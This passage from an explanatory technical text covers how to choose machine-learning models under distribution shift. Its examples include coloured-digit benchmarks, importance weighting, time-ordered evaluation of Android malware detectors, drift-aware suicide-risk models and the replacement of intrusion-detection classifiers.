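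This probably explains why ordinary training with leave-one-domain-out selection scored close to chance in DomainBed, at 46.0% and 46.6% on the two unflipped targets. Retraining the chosen configuration on both sources doesn't help if its hyperparameters prevent it from learning. The example is extreme because the pattern learned from one source is reversed in the source left out, and the problem would be smaller in a dataset with more domains.

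### Invariant risk minimisation under two selection rules

*Invariant risk minimisation* tries to prevent a network from using colour in the first place. It treats the network as a feature extractor $\phi$ followed by a classifier $w$, and requires the same classifier to be optimal in every source domain:

$$\min_{\phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R_e(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{v} R_e(v \circ \phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

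Here $R_e$ is the risk in domain $e$. If $\phi$ extracts colour, the best probability to assign to the matching class is 90% in one source domain and 80% in the other, so no single classifier is optimal in both. If $\phi$ extracts shape, the best probability is 75% in both domains, so one classifier can satisfy the constraint.

In practice, a penalty replaces the constraint, and the developer has to choose its weight. If the penalty is too weak, the network can still learn colour. *Fishr* (2021) reports that the original Colored MNIST experiment used a penalty weight of about 91,257 and a warm-up period of 190 steps, both chosen by a random search over 50 trials.

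The table gives the results in DomainBed by target domain.

| Training and selection | Colour matches in 90% | In 80% | In 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, pooled | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Invariant, pooled | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 | 51.8 |
| Ordinary, oracle | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 | 58.5 |
| Invariant, oracle | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 70.2 |

Invariant risk minimisation is no better than ordinary training with pooled selection, but it leads by almost 12 points with oracle selection, and the entire gain comes from the flipped domain. The 20 configurations evidently included some that relied mostly on shape, but pooled validation rejected them because they were less accurate on the source data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* reports that its method does worse on the training domains and better on the test domain. The advantage on Colored MNIST therefore depends on labels from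 the target domain, which a deployer doesn't have.

A developer who already knows that colour is the problem can more simply convert the images to greyscale. The method would be valuable if it found shortcuts nobody has noticed, but the evidence that it does is weak. On the other six DomainBed datasets, it averages 1.8 points less than ordinary training, even with oracle selection. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also constructs variants of the coloured-digit problem in which the practical form of the method fails to find the invariant predictor. In one variant, shape matches the label 90% of the time, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one source and 75% in the other.

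No rule that uses only source data can match the oracle in every case, as *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves. If two models give different answers to some input, one possible target contains only that input, with the first model's answer as the correct label, and another contains the same input with the second model's answer as the correct label. The source data are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only them can't pick the right model in both. The proof allows any target, so such a rule could still work on the shifts developers usually meet.

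### Scoring the worst group

Worst-group selection applies the worst-case rule to groups of validation examples, treating each group as a condition. It can reject the colour model without any target data. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, it made a difference of about 15 points.

The result depends on how the developer draws the groups. For the coloured digits, there are two obvious ways to divide the source data:

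| Model | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Lowest by domain | Colour matches | Colour misleads | Lowest by colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 90% | 80% | 80% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The rule picks the colour model if the groups are the domains, but it picks the shape model, which is the right choice for the flipped target, if the groups separate images whose colour matches the label from images whose colour doesn't. The colour model gets every mismatched image wrong. These are 15% of the source images, too few to change the pooled ranking, but the errors are clear when the mismatched images are scored as their own group.

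Grouping by the shortcut requires someone to suspect it and record it for every validation example. Worst-domain selection needs only domain labels, which are usually easier to get. *WOODS* (2022), a set of benchmarks for time series, uses average-domain and worst-domain validation for problems where the developer has access to all the domains. When the target is a new domain, though, the source domain with the lowest score may be nothing like it. The lowest score also depends on a single measurement, so noise affects it more than it affects an average.

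### A rule frozen before the test

A more complex rule can combine the pooled score with the differences between domains. A researcher who tries enough combinations on the same benchmarks will find one that seems to work, so the rule needs testing on datasets not used to design it. Zaveri (2026) ran such a test in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*.

Zaveri first tried a score that equally weighted the mean and the minimum of the leave-one-domain-out accuracies. Compared with pooled validation under the same search method, selecting models by this score changed accuracy on PACS by −0.12 points (interval −1.03 to +0.83). On product reviews it lowered accuracy by 0.34 points (interval 0.05 to 0.65), despite using three training runs per configuration where pooled validation used one.

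A second rule came out of a study of VLCS and Office-Home, for which Zaveri measured the target accuracy of all 64 configurations in each task. The rule first shortlists the 16 configurations with the best pooled scores. Among these, it picks the one with the highest value of

$$\bar A(c) - \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\left(A_e(c) - \bar A(c)\right)^2}$$

averaged over three training seeds. This is the leave-one-domain-out mean minus the standard deviation between domains. To take invented scores, a configuration with 80% in each of three domains gets 80, while one with 90%, 85% and 71% has a higher mean of 82 but a standard deviation of 8, and gets 74. The rule prefers the first.

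Zaveri fixed the rule before training anything on two new datasets. Terra Incognita has four camera locations, and SVIRO has pictures of the rear seats of ten car models. For each of the 14 target domains, he trained two configurations with five seeds each, one chosen by the rule and the other by pooled validation, and compared their balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies).

| | Mean difference from pooled validation | Targets won and lost |
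|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | +0.444 points | 2 won, 2 lost |
| SVIRO | −0.251 points | 3 won, 7 lost |
| Both, weighted equally | +0.097 points (−0.685 to +0.960) | 5 won, 9 lost |

The average gain was close to zero, and the interval is consistent with a modest gain or a modest loss. Results for individual targets varied much more. The frozen rule gained 2.7 points at one camera location and lost 4.3 on one car model.

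In all 14 cases, the chosen configuration had a better mean-minus-deviation score on the source domains than the pooled winner, but it did better on the target in only five. Consistency between the sources was a poor guide to these targets. This can happen with the coloured digits because the colour model still scores higher than the shape model, 80 to 75. Its source accuracies of 90% and 80% have a mean of 85 and a standard deviation of 5.

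There may also have been little room to improve on pooled validation. On the eight development tasks, the configuration it chose was on average 0.94 points behind the best of the 64, and part of that gap is luck, because the best of 64 noisy measurements tends to be too high. Choosing by the leave-one-domain-out mean alone left a gap of 2.06 points. Neither rule was consistently better at ranking the full set of configurations. The mean had a higher rank correlation than the pooled score on Office-Home (0.98 against 0.94) but a lower one on VLCS (0.67 against 0.81).

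The frozen rule did worst when it chose configurations far down the pooled ranking. It won five times and lost three with configurations ranked second to eighth by pooled score, but lost all six times with those ranked ninth to sixteenth. A shorter shortlist might therefore work better, but Zaveri noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, so a new rule based on it would need to be tested on fresh datasets.

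This small study used one architecture, a pretrained ResNet-18 with most of its layers frozen, and trained each network for only 200 steps. The confirmation covered two datasets, whose tasks share source domains, so the 14 results are not independent. The results give no reason to replace pooled validation with this particular rule, but other rules or longer training might give a different answer.

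The work of Liu, Li and colleagues suggests another use for a shortlist. From each training run, they kept the checkpoints whose source accuracy was within half a point of the best, then chose the one with the most reliable probabilities on source data. Over 360 runs on Office-Home and Terra Incognita, target accuracy rose by 0.21 points, with an interval that included zero, but the predicted probabilities on target data became more reliable. The accuracy limit was essential because selecting by calibration error alone (the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy) picked the untrained network in about 95% of the Office-Home runs, with a target accuracy of 2% to 3%. An untrained network can be well calibrated because its confidence and accuracy are both low.

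### Validation sets made by clustering

Leave-one-domain-out validation requires domain labels, and those labels may not capture the differences that matter. For example, you can't tell from a hospital's name how a technician prepared each tissue sample. *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection under Domain Shift* (Napoli and White, 2025) proposes using the data to determine the split, dividing the available examples into training and validation sets that differ as much as possible, on the theory that a configuration that handles this difference will also handle others.

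The method first fine-tunes a network on all the source data and uses it to turn each example into a vector of features. It then sorts the vectors into two clusters, one for training and the other for validation. The simplest version measures the difference between the sets by the distance between their mean vectors, $\mu_T$ and $\mu_V$. For a training set of size $n_T$ and a validation set of size $n_V$,

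$$\lVert \mu_T - \mu_V \rVert^2 = \frac{n_T + n_V}{n_T\,n_V}\,(S_{\text{all}} - S_{\text{within}})$$

where $S_{\text{all}}$ is the sum of squared distances of all the vectors from their common mean, and $S_{\text{within}}$ is the corresponding sum with each vector measured from the mean of its own set. The total is fixed, and so are the sizes, so making the two sets as different as possible is the same as making each one as compact as possible. Standard clustering methods do exactly that. A constraint keeps the class proportions equal in the two sets, since otherwise all the cats might end up in training and all the dogs in validation.

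Napoli and White tested the splits on six datasets, training 5,160 models. They also tried a more flexible distance measure, an RBF kernel, and a method that blends pictures to create shifted validation examples.

| Validation set | Mean target accuracy | Share of the gap between random and oracle closed |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 74.7 | 0% |
| Blended examples | 75.2 | 10% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 75.6 | 28% |
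| Clusters, RBF kernel | 77.0 | 47% |
| Clusters, simple distance | 77.7 | 55% |
| Oracle | 80.1 | 100% |

The clustered splits closed about half the gap. The simple version's lead over the random split was larger than the margin of error, but neither version had a statistically clear lead over leave-one-domain-out validation. Napoli and White picked datasets and training algorithms for which the oracle was clearly better than a random split, because otherwise no rule could have shown an improvement. The gain would probably be smaller on a typical problem.

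Changing the split also changes the training data, so the gains might have come from better training instead of better selection. To check this, Napoli and White used the oracle to select models for every type of split. Average accuracy was then 80.1% with random splits and 80.2% to 80.4% with clustered ones, which suggests that clustered splits helped by improving selection. With leave-one-domain-out splits, it was only 76.9%, because the networks had learned from fewer domains. The researchers suggest that this lower accuracy may explain why leave-one-domain-out selection did poorly in DomainBed. The explanation is incomplete, since the procedure Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe retrains the selected model on all the source domains. However, hyperparameters that suit fewer domains may still be wrong for the full set.

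In the same study, selecting by the worst domain's validation accuracy instead of the average made no significant difference to target accuracy overall and increased the standard error. This is further evidence against relying on the minimum over domains.

Clustering works less well with many classes, because the constraint on class proportions leaves less freedom to separate the sets. In one experiment with 8,000 sound recordings, the limit was around 100 classes. If no shift is coming, a random split is better.

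A developer with a single source domain has no domain to leave out, but can artificially alter the validation images. Efthymiadis et al., in *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization*, report that this improved accuracy by 15.4% relative to standard validation when they used it to choose between training methods, but by only 1.6% when they used it to tune the learning rate. This may be because accuracy under shift varies more between training methods than between learning rates.

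### Reweighting with unlabelled target data

Often the developer can collect inputs from the target domain but has no labels for them. For example, a new camera may already be recording, but nobody has identified the objects in its pictures. Importance weighting, the correction for covariate shift, needs only these unlabeled inputs from the target domain.

Suppose that 80% of the training and validation images show daytime scenes and 20% show night-time scenes, while the camera will record 30% by day and 70% by night. Each daytime image then gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and each night-time image a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. With invented accuracies for two models, the scores are:

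| Model | Day | Night | Unweighted score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 88.0% | 70.5% |
| B | 88% | 80% | 86.4% | 82.4% |

Model A leads model B by 1.6 points before weighting but trails it by 11.9 points afterward. B is the better choice whenever the night-time share exceeds about 26%, so the developer doesn't need to know that share precisely.

Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because a few examples may carry most of the weight. A common approximation for the effective number of examples is $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. For 1,000 validation images in the proportions above, it is about 390. If only 1% of the images showed night-time scenes, ten images would each carry a weight of 70, and the effective number would fall to about 20.

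Real images don't fall into two clear categories, so the developer has to estimate the weights with a classifier. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested this on VisDA, a dataset whose source images are computer renderings and whose target images are photographs. The team trained networks with different hyperparameters on labelled renderings and unlabelled photographs, then used each of several rules to select one.

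| Selection rule | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|
| Unweighted source validation | 66.4% |
| Importance weighting, fixed pretrained features | 54.7% |
| Importance weighting, each candidate's own features | 70.2% |
| The same, with a variance correction | 72.4% |
| Oracle | 72.6% |

Selecting with standard importance weighting gave a network almost 12 points worse than selecting with unweighted validation. You et al. attribute this to the large difference between the pretrained features of renderings and those of photographs, which makes the weights unstable. Some photographs may also have no close counterpart among the renderings, a gap that weighting cannot correct.

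*Deep embedded validation* computes the weights from the features of the network under evaluation. These networks had learned to represent renderings and photographs similarly, so the two sets overlap more and the weights are less extreme. The variance correction uses the fact that the weights should average 1. If they average more in a particular validation set, the estimated risk is probably too high, so the method lowers it in proportion to how closely the average weight and the estimated risk vary together.

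This method came within 0.2 points of the oracle on VisDA and within about 0.4 on Office-31, a set of office objects in three kinds of picture. But it assumes that examples with the same features have the same label probabilities in both domains, which unlabelled data can't confirm. If a network represented photographs of buses in the same way as renderings of trains, the overlap would be good and the weights moderate, but the estimated accuracy would be wrong. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) compared selection criteria that use no target labels and found that some predicted test accuracy better than others. The best ones worked better on target inputs that the network had not used during training.

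Importance weighting also fails on the coloured digits. Unlabelled target images do show that something has changed, since colour and shape point to the same class in only 30% of them, compared with 67.5% of the source images. But the relation between colour and label has changed too, and the weights can't correct for that. With exact weights, the estimates would be:

| Model | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate | True accuracy on the target |
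|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 85% | 74% | 10% |
| Shape only | 75% | 53% | 75% |

Weighting lowers both estimates and makes the colour model's lead larger, although the shape model is better by 65 points.

Twenty labelled target images would be enough to reveal the mistake, because the colour model would get about two right and the shape model about fifteen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly note, about their own benchmarks, that the easiest option for someone who wants to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of cartoons. You et al. object that labelled target examples are often more useful for training than for selection. That may be true of a few thousand labels, but twenty are too few to train a network well and can still rule out a bad candidate.

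## Choosing a model when the data keep changing

A small labelled sample from the target domain can show which model to deploy, but only while that domain stays the same. The data that malware detectors classify change every month, as criminals write new malicious programs and the operating system gains functions that both harmless and malicious apps start to use. A developer has to compare candidate detectors on past data, although the chosen one will have to classify apps that nobody has written yet.

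### Android detectors that had trained on the future

Published detectors of Android malware have reached F1 scores of 0.99. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious apps the detector flags), so 1 is perfect. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argues that much of this success came from how researchers split their data.

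Many of those researchers used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the apps at random into ten parts and tests a detector on each part after training it on the other nine. But malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split puts members of almost every family into the training data. A detector tested on an app from 2015 may have been trained on related apps from 2016. In real use, new families keep appearing that were not in the training data.

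To measure the effect, Pendlebury and colleagues took 129,728 apps dated January 2014 to December 2016 from AndroZoo, a public archive. They counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and as harmless if none did, and left out the rest. They kept malware at about 10% of the total, close to most estimates for Android. They then tested two well-known detectors. Drebin is a linear classifier that uses features such as an app's permissions and the system functions it calls, and MaMaDroid is a random forest that uses patterns in how those functions call one another.

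| How the data were split | Drebin, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| At random, ten-fold | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Test includes apps older than the training data | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles deployment. The third row allows a shortcut. If the malware is older than the harmless apps, a detector can recognise harmless apps by their use of system functions that did not exist when the malware was written.

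The proportion of malware in the data also affects the score. MaMaDroid's best published score came from data with 86% malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the proportion to 90% in both training and testing, the two detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96, even when tested in time order. A program that flagged every app would do about as well on the same data, scoring 0.95, because its precision would be 0.9 and its recall 1.

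Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test of a malware detector. Every training app must be older than every test app, the malicious and harmless apps in each test window must date from the same period, and the proportion of malware in the test data must match the proportion the detector will meet in use.

### Area under time

A single score for two years doesn't show whether a detector declined slowly or collapsed after three months. Pendlebury and colleagues score each month separately and combine the results into a measure called *area under time* (AUT). If $F_k$ is the score in month $k$ of $N$ months, then

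$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{F_1 + F_2}{2} + \frac{F_2 + F_3}{2} + \dots + \frac{F_{N-1} + F_N}{2}\right)$$

This takes the average of each pair of adjacent monthly scores and then averages the results. Here is an example with invented scores:

| Detector | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.700 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.735 |

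Detector A is better in the first month, and B is better over the whole period. Over the first three months, A's AUT is 0.775 and B's is 0.740, so A is the better choice for a developer who retrains every three months, and B is the better choice for one who retrains every four. AUT is useful for choosing a model only if it is calculated over the same length of time that the developer plans to use the model.

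The real detectors showed a similar reversal. Pendlebury and colleagues added a third, a neural network that uses Drebin's features. Drebin was ahead for the first few months, but over the full 24 months the network had an AUT of 0.64, against 0.58 for Drebin and 0.32 for MaMaDroid. Someone choosing by the best published scores would have picked MaMaDroid, the worst of the three. In random cross-validation with a realistic share of malware, the network and Drebin would have scored about the same.

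The network lost its lead on a larger dataset. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the study, in a paper also titled *TESSERACT*, to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. With a random split, Drebin scored 0.85 and the network 0.84. After training on 2014 and testing on the next four years, Drebin scored 0.47 and the network 0.36. The extended study used only the 10,000 features to which Drebin's own classifier gave the most weight, which might have favoured Drebin, although it found that dropping the other features hardly changed either detector's results. Time-ordered testing clearly exposed inflated scores in both studies. It was less reliable for choosing between two detectors of similar quality, since the winner changed with the sample and the length of the test.

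A developer also can't measure the two-year AUT of a new model without waiting two years. The developer can instead run a backtest, training each candidate on data up to two years ago and scoring it on the data since then. This tests the training procedure rather than the model that will be deployed, which will be trained on newer data. The developer therefore has to assume that the next two years will favour the same procedure as the last two did.

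Pendlebury and colleagues use a small backtest to choose how much malware to include in training. They split the training data by date, train on the earlier part with between 10% and 50% malware, and keep the proportion that gives the best AUT on the later part without exceeding a limit on errors. When all the training data come from one year, as in their main experiments, the later part can cover only a few months, so the backtest can't identify a detector that will perform well for a year and fail in the next.

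### Malware benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks cover longer periods and confirm that detectors become less accurate on newer apps. *LAMDA* (2025), which spans 12 years, tested four common kinds of classifier. All four did well on apps from the training period, much worse on apps from 2016 and 2017, and worse still on apps from 2018 to 2025. *McNdroid* (2026) contains 858,859 samples from 1,354 malware families and describes the apps by their code, their behaviour when run and their internal structure. Researchers can use it to check whether one of these kinds of information goes out of date more slowly than the others.

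Some researchers already select detectors by AUT. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition with three parts. In one, detectors are trained on apps from 2017 to 2019 and tested on four rounds of apps from 2020 to 2022, and the detector with the highest AUT wins. Unlike the other two parts, this one sets no explicit limit on false alarms, so the winner may raise more false alarms than a phone user would tolerate.

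A backtest may need more than one cut-off date. *AndroTruth* (2025) tested programs that assign malware to families, training them on samples from before a given year and testing them on later ones. One program's accuracy was about 3% when the cut-off was 2020 or 2021, and 75.6% when it was 2022. Its F1 score averaged over families stayed at about 20% or lower, so the jump in accuracy probably came from a few large families. A developer who had tried only the 2022 cut-off could have greatly overestimated the program.

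*Moirae* (2026) reports a malware detector that lost little accuracy on newer apps. The detector is a group of cooperating AI agents that judge an app by its behaviour and need no training on labelled apps. The paper compares it with older detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016. The accuracy of one older detector fell from 92.46% on apps from 2017 to 61.50% on apps from 2021, while the agents' accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%. The agents' recall was lower, at about 77% on apps from 2021, because some malware turns harmful only under conditions that the test run didn't trigger.

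The developers reported these figures themselves, and the comparison may not respect time order. If the agents use a model pretrained on text from after 2016, that text may describe malware that did not exist when the older detectors' training data ended. The same problem can affect any backtest of a pretrained model on events from before its training ended.

### How far back validation data should go

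A developer who can frequently change models only needs to find the candidate that works best now. Labelled examples from the last month are the most relevant, but there may be too few to estimate each model's performance precisely. Adding older examples makes the estimates more precise, but those examples may reflect conditions that no longer hold. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) proposes an *adaptive rolling window*, which uses the data to decide how many past periods to include.

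Suppose that the developer estimates a model's present error by averaging its losses over the last $k$ months. The estimate can be off for two reasons, and with invented numbers they might add up like this:

| Window | Sampling error | Bias from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.04 | 0 | 0.0400 |
| 4 months | 0.02 | 0.0075 | 0.0275 |
| 16 months | 0.01 | 0.0375 | 0.0475 |

Quadrupling the data halves the sampling error, but each extra month adds 0.0025 to the bias. Of the three windows, four months is the best. If the data drifted faster, the best window would be shorter.

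In practice, the developer doesn't know the bias and has to estimate it by comparing windows. Let $\hat R_k$ be the average loss over the last $k$ months and $s_k$ a bound on its sampling error. In simplified form, the estimated bias of window $k$ is

$$\hat b_k = \max_{i \le k}\ \max\left(0,\ |\hat R_k - \hat R_i| - s_k - s_i\right)$$

and the method uses the window with the lowest $\hat b_k + s_k$. If a long window and a short one disagree by more than sampling error can explain, the excess is evidence of drift.

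Suppose a model's measured error is 20% over one month, 19.5% over four months and 13% over sixteen, with the sampling errors in the table. The sixteen-month figure differs from the four-month figure by 6.5 points. Sampling error can explain 3 of those points, so the estimated bias is 3.5, and adding the sixteen-month sampling error of 1 point gives a total of 4.5. The four-month figure differs from the one-month figure by only half a point, well under the 6 points that sampling error can explain, so its estimated bias is zero and its total is 2 points. The total for the single month is 4 points, so the method uses four months, which has the lowest total.

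Han, Huang and Wang compare two models by applying the same procedure to the difference between the models' losses on each example. Drift that affects both models equally then cancels out. If two detectors each lose ten points in a year but one always stays two points ahead, a year of data gives a good estimate of the gap between them, even though it gives a misleading estimate of either detector's error.

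When there are many candidates, the method runs a single-elimination tournament. It pairs the candidates, keeps the better model of each pair, and repeats until one remains. With 64 candidates, that takes 63 comparisons in six rounds, and each comparison can use a window of a different length. Han, Huang and Wang prove that the winner is close to the best candidate for the current period.

The newest labels may be unreliable. Pendlebury and colleagues cite earlier work which found that antivirus verdicts on an app take about a year to settle. If last month's labels are unreliable, the shortest window is biased too, although the method treats it as the only unbiased window.

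Even a perfect estimate of present error doesn't forecast the next change. With the two invented detectors above, a developer who chooses by present error would pick A in the first month, when A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.75. If the developer can switch every month without delay, they use A for two months and then B for two, and average about 0.79, better than either detector alone. If they have to rely on the previous month's scores, they switch a month late and average about 0.76, which is still better than either alone. But if they have to commit to one detector for all four months, they choose A and average 0.70, when B would have averaged 0.735.

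### Training a model for drift in advance

Hospitals often can't replace a model every few months, because new labels need expert work and each update may need approval. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents ADAPT, a method that tries to make a model last longer by preparing it for plausible changes in the data. "Adversarial" here refers to a worst-case calculation, not to an actual opponent.

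ADAPT has three steps:

1. Fit a separate logistic regression to each past year, and one more to half of the current year's data. Each of these models is a list of coefficients $\beta$, with one number for each feature.
2. Treat every weighted average of these lists as a possible future relation between features and outcome. Keep only the averages that predict the other half of the current data well enough. The limit on the loss is halfway between the loss of the current-year model and the loss of the best mixture of past models.
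3. Choose the coefficients that do best in the worst of the remaining futures, where "best" means the greatest improvement over the current-year model.

Write $\beta_0$ for the current-year model, $C$ for the set of mixtures that survive the second step, and $H$ for a matrix that measures how steeply the loss rises as the coefficients move. After an approximation, the third step reduces to

$$\beta_{\text{ADAPT}} = \arg\min_{\beta \in C}\ (\beta_0 - \beta)^\top H\,(\beta_0 - \beta)$$

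ADAPT therefore picks the plausible mixture closest to the current-year model. To see why, suppose a single coefficient is 1.0 in the current-year model and its plausible future values range from 0.4 to 0.8. Using 0.8 brings the coefficient closer to every value in that range than leaving it at 1.0. Using 0.6 would be no improvement if the true value turned out to be 0.8, because 0.6 and 1.0 are equally far from 0.8.

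If the current-year model meets the limit on the loss, it is the closest member of $C$ and ADAPT returns it unchanged. This happens whenever that model predicts the held-out current data at least as well as the best mixture of past models. So ADAPT uses past models only when they help to predict current data, and it adds no protection against drift for a hospital with plenty of current data. In the simulations by Xiong and colleagues, ADAPT approached the current-year model as the amount of current data grew.

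### ADAPT and suicide risk at two health systems

Xiong and colleagues tested the method on the records of 412,943 patients at Mass General Brigham and 235,097 at Duke University's health system in North Carolina, all with a mental health diagnosis. For each patient, they picked one visit at random and tried to predict whether the records would show a suicide attempt within a year. The data covered the US switch to a new system of diagnostic codes and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

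All the models in the table were trained on Mass General Brigham data. The first two columns of results show the average AUC on patients from the same year as the model's most recent training data. The last two show the average AUC in 2020 for models whose training data ended before 2020, in some cases by a decade.

| Method | Mass General Brigham, same year | Duke, same year | Mass General Brigham, 2020 | Duke, 2020 |
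|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.846 | 0.881 | 0.800 |
| One model for all years so far | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.771 |
| TransGLM, which pulls the current model towards similar past ones | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.850 | 0.770 |
| Current year only | 0.763 | 0.799 | 0.829 | 0.758 |
| Maximin, the worst case over all past mixtures | 0.730 | 0.749 | 0.808 | 0.730 |

ADAPT came first in every column. Part of its advantage is unrelated to drift, since it also came first on patients from the most recent year in its training data. Pooling all the years did better than training on the current year alone, which suggests that a single year had too few suicide attempts to fit a good model.

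The researchers also measured how much the models' performance declined with age. They compared an older model with a new one on the same patients, then divided the difference in AUC by the amount the new model's AUC exceeded 0.5. If the new model reaches 0.80 and the old one 0.77, the old one has lost 0.03 out of 0.30, or 10%. At Mass General Brigham, ADAPT lost 2.6% after two years and 7.7% after eight, while the model for all years so far lost 5.1% and 12.1%. TransGLM and the current-year model each lost more than 17% after eight years.

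Maximin had the lowest AUC in every column, but it lost only 5.2% after eight years, so a developer who selected for slow ageing over that period would have chosen it. It aged slowly because its predictions were weak from the start. Maximin applies a worst-case rule to every mixture of past years, including those that no longer fit current patients at all, which made it too cautious. ADAPT applies the same kind of rule to far fewer possible futures.

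That list includes only futures that resemble mixtures of past years. The mathematics also assumes that the mix of patients and features stays the same and only their relation to the outcome changes, but new diagnostic codes change the features too. In simulations with a sudden break, models did worst when they were trained before the break and tested after it, and larger breaks reduced their performance more. ADAPT also declined, but more slowly than the others. Xiong and colleagues say that unprecedented events, such as a new pandemic, would need additional strategies.

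### When a retrained model should replace the current one

Many systems instead compare incoming data with older data, and when a statistical test detects a difference, they retrain the model and deploy the new version. But the data can change in ways that don't hurt the current model, and the new one may be worse. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) studies the decision to replace a model in network intrusion detection, where a classifier separates attacks from ordinary traffic.

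Let $h$ be the current model, $h'$ the challenger, and $W_{t+1}, \dots, W_{t+H}$ the next $H$ batches of traffic after time $t$. The value of replacing $h$ is

$$V = \sum_{k=1}^{H} w_k\left[\text{BA}(h', W_{t+k}) - \text{BA}(h, W_{t+k})\right]$$

where BA is balanced accuracy and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. Nobody knows this value at time $t$, so a replacement rule has to predict it from something the operator can measure.

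The drift score did not predict how much a replacement would help. Across 250 alarms, its correlation with the challenger's advantage over the next five batches was between −0.01 and 0.05 in the three settings tested. The current model's accuracy over the previous five batches was a much better predictor, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.70. A replacement tended to help more when the current model had been less accurate. This is partly mechanical, because a model that is already right 95% of the time leaves little room for improvement. It is still a good reason to use some labels to track the current model's accuracy instead of relying on a drift alarm.

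### Giving the challenger a fair comparison

In their early experiments, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found that automatic replacement could do harm. On ToN-IoT, one of three collections of network traffic, it lowered balanced accuracy by 4.95 points on average in one set of runs, compared with never replacing the model. But the challenger was at a disadvantage in those runs because it had to use feature scaling fitted to the current model's old training data. When each challenger fitted its own scaling, replacement raised accuracy on the same traffic by 1.03 points.

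The challengers had also learned from only 512 examples per class, compared with 2,000 for the current model. To isolate the effect of having less training data, the researchers proposed replacements at random times in traffic that did not drift, to mimic false alarms. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in points, when the operator always accepted the challenger.

| Traffic collection | Challenger with 512 examples per class | Challenger with 2,000 |
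|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | −1.70 | +0.19 |
| UNSW-NB15 | −0.65 | −0.02 |
| ToN-IoT | −0.24 | −0.01 |

Without drift, replacing a sound model with a challenger trained on a quarter as much data lowers accuracy. With equal amounts of data, the average effect is close to zero, as expected, since the challenger is just another run of the same procedure. When traffic did drift, raising the challenger's data from 512 to 2,000 examples per class added 0.53, 1.67 and 0.38 points in the final version of the experiment, mainly by reducing false alarms.

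A less demanding safeguard is to test the challenger before accepting it. The researchers labelled 32 recent connections, half of them attacks, and accepted the challenger only if it did better on them than the current model. In the traffic without drift, this check removed most of the loss caused by challengers with little data. It gave no benefit on average once the challenger had as much data as the current model. The check is also crude, because if exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of connections, only about three of the 32 examples help distinguish them.

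The researchers also replayed 13 streams of real traffic in their original order. On every stream, always replacing the model did at least as well as keeping the old one. Two of the streams show how the best policy depended on the current model's state. The last three columns give the gain in points over never replacing the model.

| Stream | Accuracy without replacement | Always replace | Check on 32 labels | Check with a formal statistical guarantee |
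|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017, trained on Wednesday, tested on Friday | 51.8% | +35.3 | +28.8 | +0.9 |
| UNSW-NB15, trained on the first 20% | 82.9% | +8.4 | +11.1 | +10.8 |

In the first stream, a type of attack that was new to the current model appeared on Friday, and the model's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance. Any delay in replacing it did substantial harm, and the strictest check missed nearly all the possible gain because it required more evidence than it could collect. In the second stream, the current model still worked fairly well, and being selective about replacing it seemed to help. These comparisons are descriptive, but they suggest that an operator should measure the current model's performance first and require less evidence for a replacement when the current model has clearly failed.

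The 32 labels are hard to get when attacks are rare. If 1% of connections are attacks, a random sample of 32 contains no attack about 72% of the time, and an operator would have to inspect about 1,600 connections to find 16 attacks. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found that their check no longer protected against harmful replacements when 1% of connections were attacks.

### Choosing a retraining policy in hindsight

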